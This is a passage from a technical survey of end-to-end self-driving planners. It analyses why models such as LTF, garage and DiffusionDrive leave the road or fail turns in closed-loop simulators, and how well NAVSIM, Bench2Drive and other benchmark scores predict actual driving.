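It is clearer how LTF fails than why it leads. On 3,625 validation scenes, it had 11 at-fault collisions and 92 road exits. In most exits, the planned path crossed the road edge by a few decimetres. LTF's top-down map usually showed road where the plan crossed the edge, so checking the plan against that map caught only 27 of 113 exits in one test.

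Shu and colleagues therefore trained a second trajectory decoder on the same frozen features, with a penalty of

$$\max(0,\;0.15-d),$$

where $d$ is the distance in metres between the planned outline of the car and the road edge, negative once the car is over it. An outline 5 centimetres inside the edge adds 0.10 to the loss. DriveSafer needed a map while driving, whereas this decoder uses one only during training. In the 2,618 development scenes where it made at least half of the plans, exits fell from 101 to 42, although the car's path typically moved by only 11 centimetres. The exits were real violations of the benchmark's rule, but such a small shift suggests that many were much less serious than a car driving off into a field.

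In 11 of 69 exits that remained with the new decoder, the car was on the human driver's own path when it crossed the edge. An error in the map or in the simulated car's size may explain these 11 exits.

LTF also had trouble with stopping and starting. Half of the at-fault collisions that remained after the exits were reduced happened because the car drove past the point where the human had stopped behind another vehicle. In 180 of 201 Las Vegas scenes that began at a standstill, LTF's plan accelerated before the human did, but never when another vehicle was within 10 metres. This is nearly the reverse of the inertia problem. LTF receives two front-camera images taken a second apart, and when the car is standing still, they contain little evidence of when to go.

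GuardLTF adds hand-written rules for these situations, such as keeping a stopped car in place until the vehicle ahead moves away. These rules and the final version of the new decoder together reduced the number of incidents from 103 to 45, of which 38 were still road exits.

### An ordinary turn

These scores don't show whether a planner can make a basic maneuver such as a left turn at a crossroads. On HUGSIM, failed turns account for only 8 to 12% of the points that three planners lose. Gao and colleagues therefore built *LaWanle* from 269 turns of about 90 degrees (99 from HUGSIM, 57 from AlpaSim and 113 from Odyssey) and tested six released planners.

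One of the six, called garage, belongs to the TransFuser family. Its released checkpoint is named "LTF-base" and comes from the same public software as the LTF that Shu and colleagues used. The model has one camera and no LiDAR, and receives three target points, 40, 60 and 80 metres ahead along the route. DiffusionDrive is not among the six.

NAVSIM results don't predict the planners' poor performance in these turns. In 2,406 NAVSIM scenes where the human turned by at least 30 degrees, four of the planners, including garage, produced a successful plan 86 to 95% of the time. In closed loop, the six planners passed 36% of the turns on average, and those four alone also averaged 36%. The closed-loop rule was more lenient, since it allowed a car to run a red light or cross a lane marking.

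About half of the NAVSIM scenes begin when the car is already turning, so continuing its motion is enough. Even at the start of a turn, a plan that goes straight rarely leaves the road within 4 seconds. Removing garage's target points lowered its extended NAVSIM score by less than half a point, but its pass rate on turns fell by 7 percentage points on AlpaSim, 19 on Odyssey and 29 on HUGSIM. Without target points, it went straight or turned the wrong way in 39% of its HUGSIM attempts.

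The table shows how garage's turns ended, with target points:

| Outcome | AlpaSim | Odyssey | HUGSIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed | 54% | 41% | 51% |
| Left the road | 17% | 26% | 22% |
| At-fault collision with a vehicle | 4% | 5% | 5% |
| Did not take the turn | 0% | 0% | 3% |
| Stalled | 17% | 12% | 17% |
| Did not reach the junction | 8% | 16% | 3% |
| *Passed by the recorded human drive* | *100%* | *89%* | *88%* |

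Across the six planners, only about one failed turn in ten ended in an at-fault collision with another vehicle. On HUGSIM, most of the cars that left the road hit something beside it, such as a parked car. The scoring rule somewhat lowers the share of vehicle collisions. On AlpaSim and Odyssey, for example, it excludes turns in which the car hit a slower vehicle before the junction.

Turning is the main difficulty for most of these planners. On Odyssey, garage and two others passed 33% to 41% of turns, but 87% to 91% of equally long straight stretches.

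### Four degrees at the junction

Gao and colleagues drove every HUGSIM turn from eight slightly different starts to find out why turns fail. Most starts were 25 metres before the junction, and some of these were shifted half a metre to one side, rotated by 3 degrees, or made 1 metre per second faster or slower. On 37% of the turns, garage passed from some starts and failed from others.

How the car approached the junction gave little indication of which starts would fail. Across five planners, four out of five starts were within 2 degrees of the successful starts' heading 10 metres before the junction, but two in five of these still failed. The difference appeared inside the junction. Five metres after entering it, the failing car was further from the human's heading than the successful one in 82% of the pairs that Gao and colleagues compared.

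They then changed the heading directly. In turns that a planner normally passed, they rotated the car on the spot at the junction entry and let the planner continue:

| Change at the entry | garage, AlpaSim | WA-JEPA, HUGSIM |
|---|---|---|
| 2 degrees towards the inside | 1 of 17 failed | 0 of 44 failed |
| 4 degrees towards the inside | 3 of 17 failed | 0 of 44 failed |
| 6 degrees towards the inside | 4 of 17 failed | 0 of 44 failed |
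| 4 degrees towards the outside | 0 of 17 failed | 14 of 44 failed |

A 4-degree heading error, if uncorrected, puts a car about a metre off its line after 15 metres. A planner that can recover should steer back, and garage did so in most runs. Because the test included only 17 turns, garage's true failure rate after a 4-degree rotation could be from about 4% to 43%.

As a control, the researchers moved the car sideways by 5 centimetres, which caused one failure in 176 runs across three planners. The shift was too small to rule out position as a cause. The eight starts are better evidence. When garage started half a metre to one side, it was still about 20 centimetres off at the junction, but its failing starts were not clearly further to the side than its passing ones.

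The second experiment used turns that a planner normally failed. Before each plan reached the controller, the researchers rotated it by the difference between the car's heading and the human driver's at that point. The typical correction on AlpaSim was 0.7 degrees, which moves a waypoint 10 metres ahead by only 12 centimetres. With this correction, garage completed 7 of 10 failed turns. With rotations of the same size in a random direction, it completed none. On Odyssey, three planners had failed 42 turns by running wide. They completed 20 of these with the correction and one with the random version.

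Both experiments support the explanation that the planner starts to turn but corrects a small heading error too weakly. This is the compounding error expected in imitation learning, and here the car has little room to recover. In 14 AlpaSim turns, 2 to 3% of garage's plans inside the junction went wrong when it planned from positions the human had reached. On seven of those turns, the share rose to 12% when garage continued from positions it had reached itself.

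The rescue does not prove that a heading error caused each failure. At every step, the correction uses the human's path, which no planner has, so it could also make up for other mistakes. The experiments don't identify which part of the network makes the model's own correction too weak. The side on which a car fails also depends partly on the controller that follows the plan.

Some turns fail before heading matters. DrivoR, which scores many candidate trajectories, often drives straight on when told to turn, because it responds to the turn command mainly at low speed. Gao and colleagues reran 110 turns it had missed, giving it a false speed reading of 2 metres per second. It then turned in 63 of them and passed 33. NAVSIM does not reveal this dependence on speed because the human driver has usually slowed down by the time the model has to turn.

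### Practice fixes steering but not braking

The same group's other paper counts failures over all 433 AlpaSim clips, not only the turns. Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Lao Siji*, adapted openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance model that keeps its lane but was not designed to turn at junctions. The table shows the causes of zero scores:

| Planner | Left the road or route | At-fault front collision | Other |
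|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 236 | 65 | 48 |
| DrivoR | 140 | 55 | 22 |
| WA-JEPA | 127 | 36 | 82 |
| openpilot, further trained on human recordings | 56 | 15 | 20 |
| garage | 29 | 31 | 3 |
| Lao Siji | 16 | 15 | 4 |

In every planner without closed-loop training, steering failures outnumber front collisions by at least 2.5 to 1. In garage and Lao Siji, the two are about equal.

The clearest comparison is between the two versions of openpilot. In Lao Siji's training, which follows the idea of DAgger, the model drives in AlpaSim, and a program with access to the map works out a path back to the lane from the positions the model reaches. Steering failures fell from 56 to 16 clips, while front collisions stayed at 15, as expected, because the program's corrections cover steering but not slowing down. Lao Siji's braking depends on a hand-written rule that limits its speed behind other vehicles.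 Without this rule, front collisions rose from 15 to 76.

No such before-and-after test exists for garage. *Lao Siji* describes it as post-trained in closed loop, while *LaWanle* lists only the driving datasets it trained on. Its low number of steering failures may also come from its target points or from training on recordings like those used to build the AlpaSim clips.

*LaWanle* tests the same adapted openpilot on turns. The model's success rate on AlpaSim rose from 19% to 51% after training on human recordings and to 76% after closed-loop training. Its success rate rose from 11% to 56% on Odyssey and from 3% to 47% on HUGSIM, although it had not been trained in either simulator.

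The researchers then tried to teach recovery directly, by pushing the car off its line at junctions and showing it the way back. The model learned to recover from these pushes, completing 23 of 27 disturbed turns, compared with 14 for a control model trained for equally long without the new examples. But it did no better than the control on ordinary turns in any of the three simulators, and its pass rate on HUGSIM was 17 percentage points lower. It had learned to rely more on the route. When the researchers shifted the route sideways by 1.75 metres, the model's plan moved by 38% of that distance, twice as far as the control's. This reliance resembles the target-point shortcut in TransFuser, and it worsens driving on Odyssey, where the route points often lie outside the lane.

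Lin and colleagues left LTF unchanged and used simulated drives from HUGSIM to train two additional networks, one to propose corrections to LTF's plans and another to choose among them. On 70 HUGSIM scenes, adding these networks raised route completion from 65% to 93% and the driving score from 46.7 to 60.0. It did not improve collision avoidance or keep the car on the road more reliably, as the collision component went from 71.3 to 70.8 and the drivable area component from 92.1 to 90.9.

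### Hand-written planners on learned perception

When a driving model hits a car, either its perception missed the car or its planning stage failed to react. Andreas Look separated these causes in November 2026 by giving 16 hand-written planners the output of UniAD's perception. The planners received only the objects, forecasts and road areas that UniAD predicted, with no map or true positions, and returned waypoints to the same controller. Look did not tune them for HUGSIM.

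Nine of the 16 scored higher than UniAD's own planner. The best one first searches for a path that a car can physically follow around stationary obstacles. It then adjusts the steering and speed over the next 3 seconds, comparing the car's planned position at each step with the forecast positions of other vehicles. It raised the HD-Score from 32.0 to 41.8.

| Inserted car | UniAD's planner | Best hand-written planner |
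|---|---|---|
| Standing | 26.6 | 45.4 |
| Oncoming | 12.5 | 30.3 |
| Crossing | 22.0 | 37.1 |

UniAD's planner hit the stationary car in 31 of 80 scenarios, while the hand-written planner hit it in 13. The hand-written planner did no better than UniAD's against cars that steer toward the ego vehicle.

UniAD's planner hit a car in 182 runs. In 31 of these, about one in six, the hand-written planner completed the route with the same perception, and Look attributes those crashes to the planning stage. Perception errors did not necessarily cause the other 151, because the hand-written planner has weaknesses of its own. Seven of the 16 hand-written planners tested did worse than UniAD's.

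Look did not repeat the test with LTF or DiffusionDrive. The test would be informative for TransFuser, which detects vehicles and draws a road map but never checks its waypoints against either.

### Could the images be at fault?

All of these failures happened in rendered images, so a planner might fail because the images confuse it. Several comparisons between real and rendered images suggest that this is not the main cause. Lin and colleagues ran three planners on real nuScenes images and on HUGSIM's versions of the same views, and the planners' errors were nearly the same on both. When UniAD drove by itself, its error became much larger. In *LaWanle*, garage made a wrong plan inside the junction in 4 of 182 moments with one type of image and in 5 of 182 with the other. Cao and colleagues had found the same on NAVSIM, where LTF's performance fell far more from a displaced starting position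 than from rendering.

The comparisons with real images are all limited to the path the recording car drove, which is also where the rendering is best. Once the simulated car is 2 metres off that path, there is no real photograph to check the rendering against.

The timing of the failures partly offsets this. In failed turns, the first wrong plan typically came when the car was 0.23 to 0.52 metres from the human's path, depending on the simulator, while in successful turns the car was typically more than 0.8 metres from it. The failures therefore began where the images should have been good. The heading correction also fixed garage's turns without any change to the simulator's rendering.

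For planners that are new to a simulator, the images and camera set-up may matter much more. *Lao Siji* reports that the four planners without AlpaSim training failed at least half of its clips, and warns that their results reflect the unfamiliar setting as much as the planner. UniAD passed 57% of the turns on HUGSIM but less than 10% on the other two simulators. On Odyssey, it completed only 54% of the straight stretches, and up to 62% of its rear view was black because the simulator has no camera covering that area. Even garage had up to 19% of its image missing on Odyssey.

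Five of the planners in *LaWanle*, including the adapted openpilot, were each tested in a simulator that their developers had used for training or for reporting results. On average, they passed 64% of the turns in that simulator and 36% in the others. Familiar images could explain part of that gap, but so could familiar streets, routes and controllers.

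## Where the tests agree and where they clash

DiffusionDrive scores four points higher than Latent TransFuser (LTF) on NAVSIM, but LTF did better on NavSafe-∞ and in the nuPlan challenge. It is therefore unclear how well a good score on one test predicts driving in another.

### Does a good NAVSIM score predict good driving?

In May 2026, Wang and colleagues collected published results for 15 planners and found eight with complete scores on both NAVSIM and Bench2Drive. TransFuser and DiffusionDrive are not among the eight.

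| Planner | PDM score (rank) | Bench2Drive driving score (rank) |
|---|---|---|
| DriveSuprim | 93.5 (1) | 83.0 (2) |
| SparseDriveV2 | 92.0 (2) | 89.2 (1) |
| SafeDrive | 91.6 (3) | 66.8 (5) |
| VADv2 | 89.3 (4) | 76.2 (3) |
| Hydra-NeXt | 88.6 (5) | 73.9 (4) |
| WoTE | 88.3 (6) | 61.7 (6) |
| Hydra-MDP | 86.5 (7) | 60.0 (7) |
| UniAD | 83.4 (8) | 45.8 (8) |

They compared the two orders with Spearman's rank correlation,

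$$\rho=1-\frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)} ,$$

where $n$ is the number of planners and $d_i$ the difference between planner $i$'s two ranks. Identical orders give 1 and reversed orders give −1. Here the squared differences add up to 8, so $\rho$ is $1-48/504$, or 0.90. For the older measure, distance from the human's path, the correlation across seven planners was −0.36. The sign is right, since a smaller error should go with a higher driving score, but a value this weak could easily be chance.

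Among the parts of the PDM score, progress predicted the driving score best (correlation 0.83), followed by staying on the drivable area (0.71), time to collision (0.59) and avoiding collisions (0.45). All eight planners score between 97.8 and 99.5 on the collision component, so they differ too little for its low correlation to show that collisions are unimportant in CARLA. One planner, SafeDrive, also accounts for much of the low value. Without it, the correlation for collisions rises to about 0.67.

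SafeDrive has the best collision component of the eight models but only the fifth-best driving score. Wang and colleagues blame excessive caution, which incurs CARLA's penalties for slow driving. That explanation doesn't fit their data very well. The driving scores they used follow the convention of reporting speed separately, and SafeDrive makes more progress on NAVSIM than VADv2 and Hydra-NeXt, which have higher driving scores on Bench2Drive.

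The correlation of 0.90 is also uncertain, with a 95% interval from roughly 0.5 to 0.98, because it is based on only eight planners. All the disagreements in rank are among the top five, and for those five alone the correlation is 0.6. Adding DiffusionDrive would lower the overall $\rho$ to 0.77, because its PDM score of 88.1 would rank it seventh of nine on NAVSIM, while the driving score of 77.7 that Fang and colleagues report would rank it third on Bench2Drive. TransFuser can't fairly be included because its NAVSIM and Bench2Drive results come from different networks.

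Pooling published numbers causes further problems. Most of the driving scores come from a single run, although the same planner's score can vary by about 5 points between runs. The planners also differ in image encoders, sensors and training data, so part of the correlation may arise simply because a stronger encoder helps on both tests. Raising one planner's NAVSIM score therefore may not make it drive better. Guan and colleagues recommend treating NAVSIM scores as proxy evidence and adding at least one test in which other road users react.

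The answer also depends on the closed-loop test. Gao and colleagues give the extended NAVSIM score of five planners on turns alone, and the share of turns each completes in three simulators:

| Planner | NAVSIM, turns only | HUGSIM | Odyssey | AlpaSim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WA-JEPA | 87.8 | 68% | 33% | 9% |
| DrivoR | 84.7 | 54% | 38% | 13% |
| garage (TransFuser family) | 82.3 | 51% | 41% | 54% |
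| AutoVLA | 78.8 | 42% | 13% | 19% |
| Adapted openpilot | 78.6 | 47% | 56% | 76% |

NAVSIM ranks the planners in nearly the same order as HUGSIM ($\rho=0.9$) and in nearly the reverse order of AlpaSim ($\rho=-0.9$). Much of this difference is probably because the developers of the two planners that do best on AlpaSim had worked with it. Still, anyone who had used only one of these two simulators would have drawn a confident and possibly wrong conclusion about NAVSIM.

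### Plans that stay close to the human path

*Guiding End-to-End Driving Models with Endpoint-Constrained Trajectory Optimization* (Zhang, Golchoubian and colleagues, September 2026) examined individual plans from VaVAM, a planner built on a video-generating network, as it drove HUGSIM's nuScenes scenes. The plans were closer to the human's path in episodes that ended in a collision (a median of 1.2 metres away) than in episodes VaVAM completed (2.0 metres).

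A small distance from the human's path was not a sign of safety here, possibly because HUGSIM inserts cars that were not in the recording. The human's path can lead straight into one of these cars, and a planner then has to leave the path to avoid it. A collision also ends the episode, perhaps before the car has drifted far.

Zhang and colleagues suspect that another cause is waypoints in the middle of a plan that are hard for a car to follow. If three waypoints at half-second steps lie 2, 5 and 6 metres ahead, the car has to drive at 4, then 6, then 2 metres per second. With waypoints at 2, 4 and 6 metres, it would reach the same place at a steady 4 metres per second. In VaVAM's plans, 44% of waypoints broke a limit on acceleration, jerk or turning, mostly in the middle of the plan.

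Their method, ECO, keeps the plan's last waypoint and the car's recent positions fixed and moves the waypoints in between. Part of what it minimises is the sum of

$$\lVert \mathbf{p}_{i+2}-2\mathbf{p}_{i+1}+\mathbf{p}_i\rVert^2 ,$$

where $\mathbf{p}_i$ is the position at step $i$. Each term is zero when the car covers the same distance in the same direction in two successive steps. Two further terms penalise sharp turns and, with a far smaller weight, departures from the original plan. ECO uses no map and takes no account of other vehicles.

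On the nuScenes scenes, it changed the average distance between VaVAM's plans and the human's path by only 3 centimetres, yet VaVAM's HUGSIM score rose from 23.1 to 39.6. UniAD's score rose from 27.8 to 37.3, although its plans moved 3 centimetres further from the human's path. A test based on distance would have shown almost no change for VaVAM and a slight decline for UniAD.

Much of VaVAM's gain comes from comfort, which HUGSIM includes in its score. On the full test set, VaVAM's comfort component rose from 14 to 97, while its collision component rose only from 52 to 54. LTF's plans were already smooth. Its score rose by 2.8 points, although its collision component fell from 44 to 38.

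AlpaSim's results are easier to interpret because it has no comfort score. ECO raised DiffusionDrive's score there from 28.9 to 35.2. With ECO, DiffusionDrive left the road in 17.1% of scenes, down from 22.2%, and had an at-fault collision in 5.5%, down from 9.3%. Some of its closed-loop failures therefore come from the shape of the path between two reasonable end points.

Changing the controller can raise a score more than ECO does. Replacing AlpaSim's default controller with a simpler one raised VaVAM's score from 11.0 to 32.8 without changing its plans, while ECO raised it to 24.5 with the default controller. A closed-loop score measures the planner and controller together, and NAVSIM's score gives little information about how well a plan suits a particular simulator's controller.

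### A comfort score for standing still

Closed-loop scores also have faults. *Comfortably Stuck* (Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer and colleagues, 2026) tested eight planners on all 220 Bench2Drive routes and found that the benchmark's comfort measure mostly reflects how long a car stands still. Comfort and time spent stationary had a correlation of 0.97 across the eight planners.

Bench2Drive divides each drive into one-second segments and counts a segment as comfortable if acceleration, jerk and turning all stay within limits taken from human driving. The code contains several errors. It is written for 10 measurements a second, but CARLA records 20, which doubles the calculated jerk. It also compares turning rates in degrees with limits in radians, which makes the rates 57 times too large. As a result, nearly every segment in which the car moves fails, and segments in which it stands still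 pass.

Correcting the code lowered the correlation to 0.66. Aghajanzadeh and colleagues then divided each route into 100 stretches of equal distance instead of into seconds, so that a stationary car scores no points. This lowered the correlation to 0.06.

| Planner | Time stationary | Original comfort | Corrected comfort | Driving score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VAD | 48% | 46.0 | 37.2 | 46.2 |
| UniAD | 46% | 39.3 | 72.9 | 37.6 |
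| TransFuser v6 | 20% | 19.6 | 29.2 | 94.5 |
| SparseDriveV2 | 7% | 7.8 | 50.3 | 87.2 |

TransFuser v6 gives a smoother ride than SparseDriveV2 by the original comfort measure, but a rougher one by the corrected measure. The correction also removes most of the evidence that good driving in CARLA has to be rough. The original comfort score fell clearly as the driving score rose, but the corrected score shows no such trade-off among planners that drive at similar speeds.

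A second fault affects the driving score. Bench2Drive's default controller calculates one steering angle from the planner's waypoints and another towards the next target point on the route. It uses the second angle if it is smaller than the first or if the tracking error is large. In some scenarios, the second angle replaces the planner's steering in more than half of the frames, so the controller corrects drift that the planner would otherwise have to correct.

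Aghajanzadeh and colleagues switched this off on ten development routes. UniAD's driving score fell from 53.4 to 19.8, while VAD's stayed at about 52. A program that uses no sensor data, drives at 5 metres per second and steers at the target points scored 48.6 on the same routes. Ten routes is a small sample, but UniAD's drop is too large to dismiss. Of the eight planners, only UniAD and VAD use the default controller, so TransFuser v6's score is unaffected. The study did not include DiffusionDrive.

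UniAD is also one of the eight planners used to calculate the rank correlation between NAVSIM and Bench2Drive. It already ranks last on both tests, so a lower driving score would leave the correlation at 0.90.

### A driving score for pushing through

Aghajanzadeh and colleagues found errors in code, but the driving score can also mislead when the code works as intended. SimLingo earned more by scraping through a blocked gap than TransFuser++ did by stopping. Bulat and colleagues propose to separate two things that the driving score mixes: whether a planner attempts a gap (commitment) and whether it gets through without contact (competence). They combine these in a measure called decision accuracy:

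$$\text{DA}=\tfrac12\big(\text{share of usable gaps passed cleanly}+\text{share of unusable gaps where the car stops}\big).$$

A planner that always stops gets 0.5, and so does one that drives cleanly through every usable gap but never stops. The table averages three scenes, the corridor between parked cars and two left turns across oncoming traffic:

| Planner | Driving score | Decision accuracy |
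|---|---|---|
| Rule-based expert | 79.8 | 0.74 |
| TransFuser v6 | 75.5 | 0.60 |
| PlanT 2.0 (three copies) | 70.4 to 72.6 | 0.47 to 0.56 |
| BridgeDrive | 71.8 | 0.26 |
| HiP-AD | 70.4 | 0.44 |
| SimLingo | 63.0 | 0.28 |
| TransFuser++ | 59.5 | 0.49 |

BridgeDrive's driving score is 12 points higher than TransFuser++'s, but its decision accuracy is about half that of TransFuser++. The two measures agree for the expert and TransFuser v6, so the driving score still has some value here, but it is least reliable where stopping is the right decision.

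The driving score can also mislead when the way is open. In the scene with a vending machine partly in the lane, the expert hit the machine every time and averaged 63.5, while TransFuser++ mostly did not continue and averaged 50.8. The score also does not count near misses. In a corridor between the machine and street barriers, 15 of 42 clean passes by TransFuser++, TransFuser v6 and BridgeDrive cleared a barrier by less than 13 centimetres, the width the researchers allow for a wing mirror. Those runs still scored between 86 and 97.

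Decision accuracy also depends on conventions, such as the safety margin required to count a gap in traffic as usable. Varying that margin between 0 and 1 second, and separately changing the threshold for counting a corridor as blocked, changed the middle of the ranking. The expert and TransFuser v6 stayed at the top, and SimLingo and BridgeDrive stayed at the bottom.

### The same planner, nine runs

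Even a well-designed score is of limited use if it changes from run to run. Chitta and colleagues trained TransFuser three times and drove each copy three times on the 36 Longest6 routes, with the braking rule always on. They did the same with LTF, whose first copy is included here:

| | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TransFuser, copy 1 | 59.5 | 44.2 | 44.9 | 49.5 |
| TransFuser, copy 2 | 51.5 | 50.9 | 52.4 | 51.6 |
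| TransFuser, copy 3 | 59.8 | 57.4 | 52.9 | 56.7 |
| LTF, copy 1 | 48.8 | 50.1 | 51.1 | 50.0 |

The first copy scored from 44 to 59 across runs with the same weights and routes. CARLA's traffic, physics and sensor noise differ each time, and one failed merge on a long route can remove nearly all of the score.

When the same trained copy of TransFuser is tested repeatedly, its scores have a standard deviation of about 5 points. Two planners with this much variation, each tested three times, would have to differ by roughly 10 points for the gap to stand out from chance. The averages of the three copies differ only slightly more than this variation alone would produce, which fits Chitta and colleagues' view that most of the randomness comes from testing rather than training.

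They warn that most CARLA papers train each planner only once and repeat just the test. Judged on only the first trained copy of each planner, LTF would have beaten TransFuser by half a point. Over all nine runs, TransFuser leads by 2.5 points, which is also too small a margin to be convincing.

NAVSIM has almost none of this test noise because it scores each plan against a fixed recording. This helps when comparing two versions of one planner, as long as a better score carries over to better driving.

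### Road exits in some tests, collisions in others

The tests also disagree about what kind of mistake is most common:

| Test | Planner | Leaving the road | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| NAVSIM, plans that score zero | DiffusionDrive | 448 | at most 205 without a road exit |
| AlpaSim, share of scenes | DiffusionDrive | 22.2% | 9.3% |
| Failed turns, three simulators | six planners | 38 to 48% | 9 to 10% |
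| CARLA, Longest6 | TransFuser | 0.04% of the distance | 2.45 vehicles per km |

Part of the contrast comes from the units. NAVSIM counts a failed plan once, however bad the failure, while a car stuck in a failed merge on Longest6 can hit more than 20 vehicles. At TransFuser's usual speed of 4 metres per second, one kilometre takes 250 seconds, so 2.45 collisions per kilometre is about 4 per 100 four-second stretches. On NAVSIM, the TransFuser baseline loses the equivalent of 2.3 full collisions per 100 plans. These rates are fairly similar, given how different the tests are. The results for leaving the road differ far more, with 7.2 exits per 100 plans on NAVSIM but only about 40 centimetres of off-road driving per kilometre in CARLA. The main open question is therefore why TransFuser stays on the road so well in CARLA.

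The difference between TransFuser and DiffusionDrive can't be the main reason, because TransFuser's NAVSIM version also leaves the road far more often than it collides, and so did LTF in the nuPlan challenge. Neither is the 2022 network, but both show that models in the TransFuser family can have this problem too.

Target points are a better candidate. On Longest6 they lie in the centre of the lane, and Jaeger and colleagues' rebuilt TransFuser began to leave its route without them. UniAD collapsed when the controller did not steer towards target points, which suggests the same.

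But target points alone don't keep a planner on the road. Gao and colleagues took garage's target points for the HUGSIM turns from the recorded human route, and the planner still left the road far more often than it hit a vehicle. The distance to the target points may contribute. On HUGSIM, the nearest one is always about 40 metres ahead, often beyond the corner, whereas a car in CARLA reaches each target point and returns to the lane centre on the way.

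Nor do planners seem to need target points as an input to show the CARLA pattern. BevAD receives only commands, and most of its infractions on Bench2Drive still involved traffic and signals. (Its controller might still use target points, as Bench2Drive's default one does.)

The evidence that road shape affects failures comes from comparing the same planner's results on turns and straight roads. On NAVSIM, garage's plans left the drivable area in 5.8% of the scenes where the human driver turned and 1.7% of those where the human drove straight. This was about 140 exits on turns and 94 on straight roads, even though there were more than twice as many straight scenes. On Odyssey, Gao and colleagues also found that garage failed on far more turns than straight stretches of the same length.

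Road shape can't explain everything, because CARLA's routes also have junctions and bends. But Chitta and colleagues trained TransFuser in all eight public towns, including the six used for Longest6. Jaeger and colleagues' rebuilt TransFuser, tested in two towns it hadn't been trained in, hit objects outside the lane 1.04 times per kilometre despite its target points, compared with 0.07 for the 2022 model on Longest6. The rebuilt version also drove about twice as fast, so familiarity with the roads may account for only part of the difference.

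Traffic density is the hardest explanation to assess because none of these studies tested one planner on the same routes with different amounts of traffic. Longest6 puts a vehicle at every place CARLA allows, while most streets in Odyssey are uncongested, so density almost certainly affects how often cars collide. But the expert drove in the same traffic as TransFuser and had about a ninth as many collisions, so dense traffic doesn't make collisions unavoidable. Density also doesn't directly explain why TransFuser so rarely leaves the road in CARLA, though it could contribute by slowing the car down.
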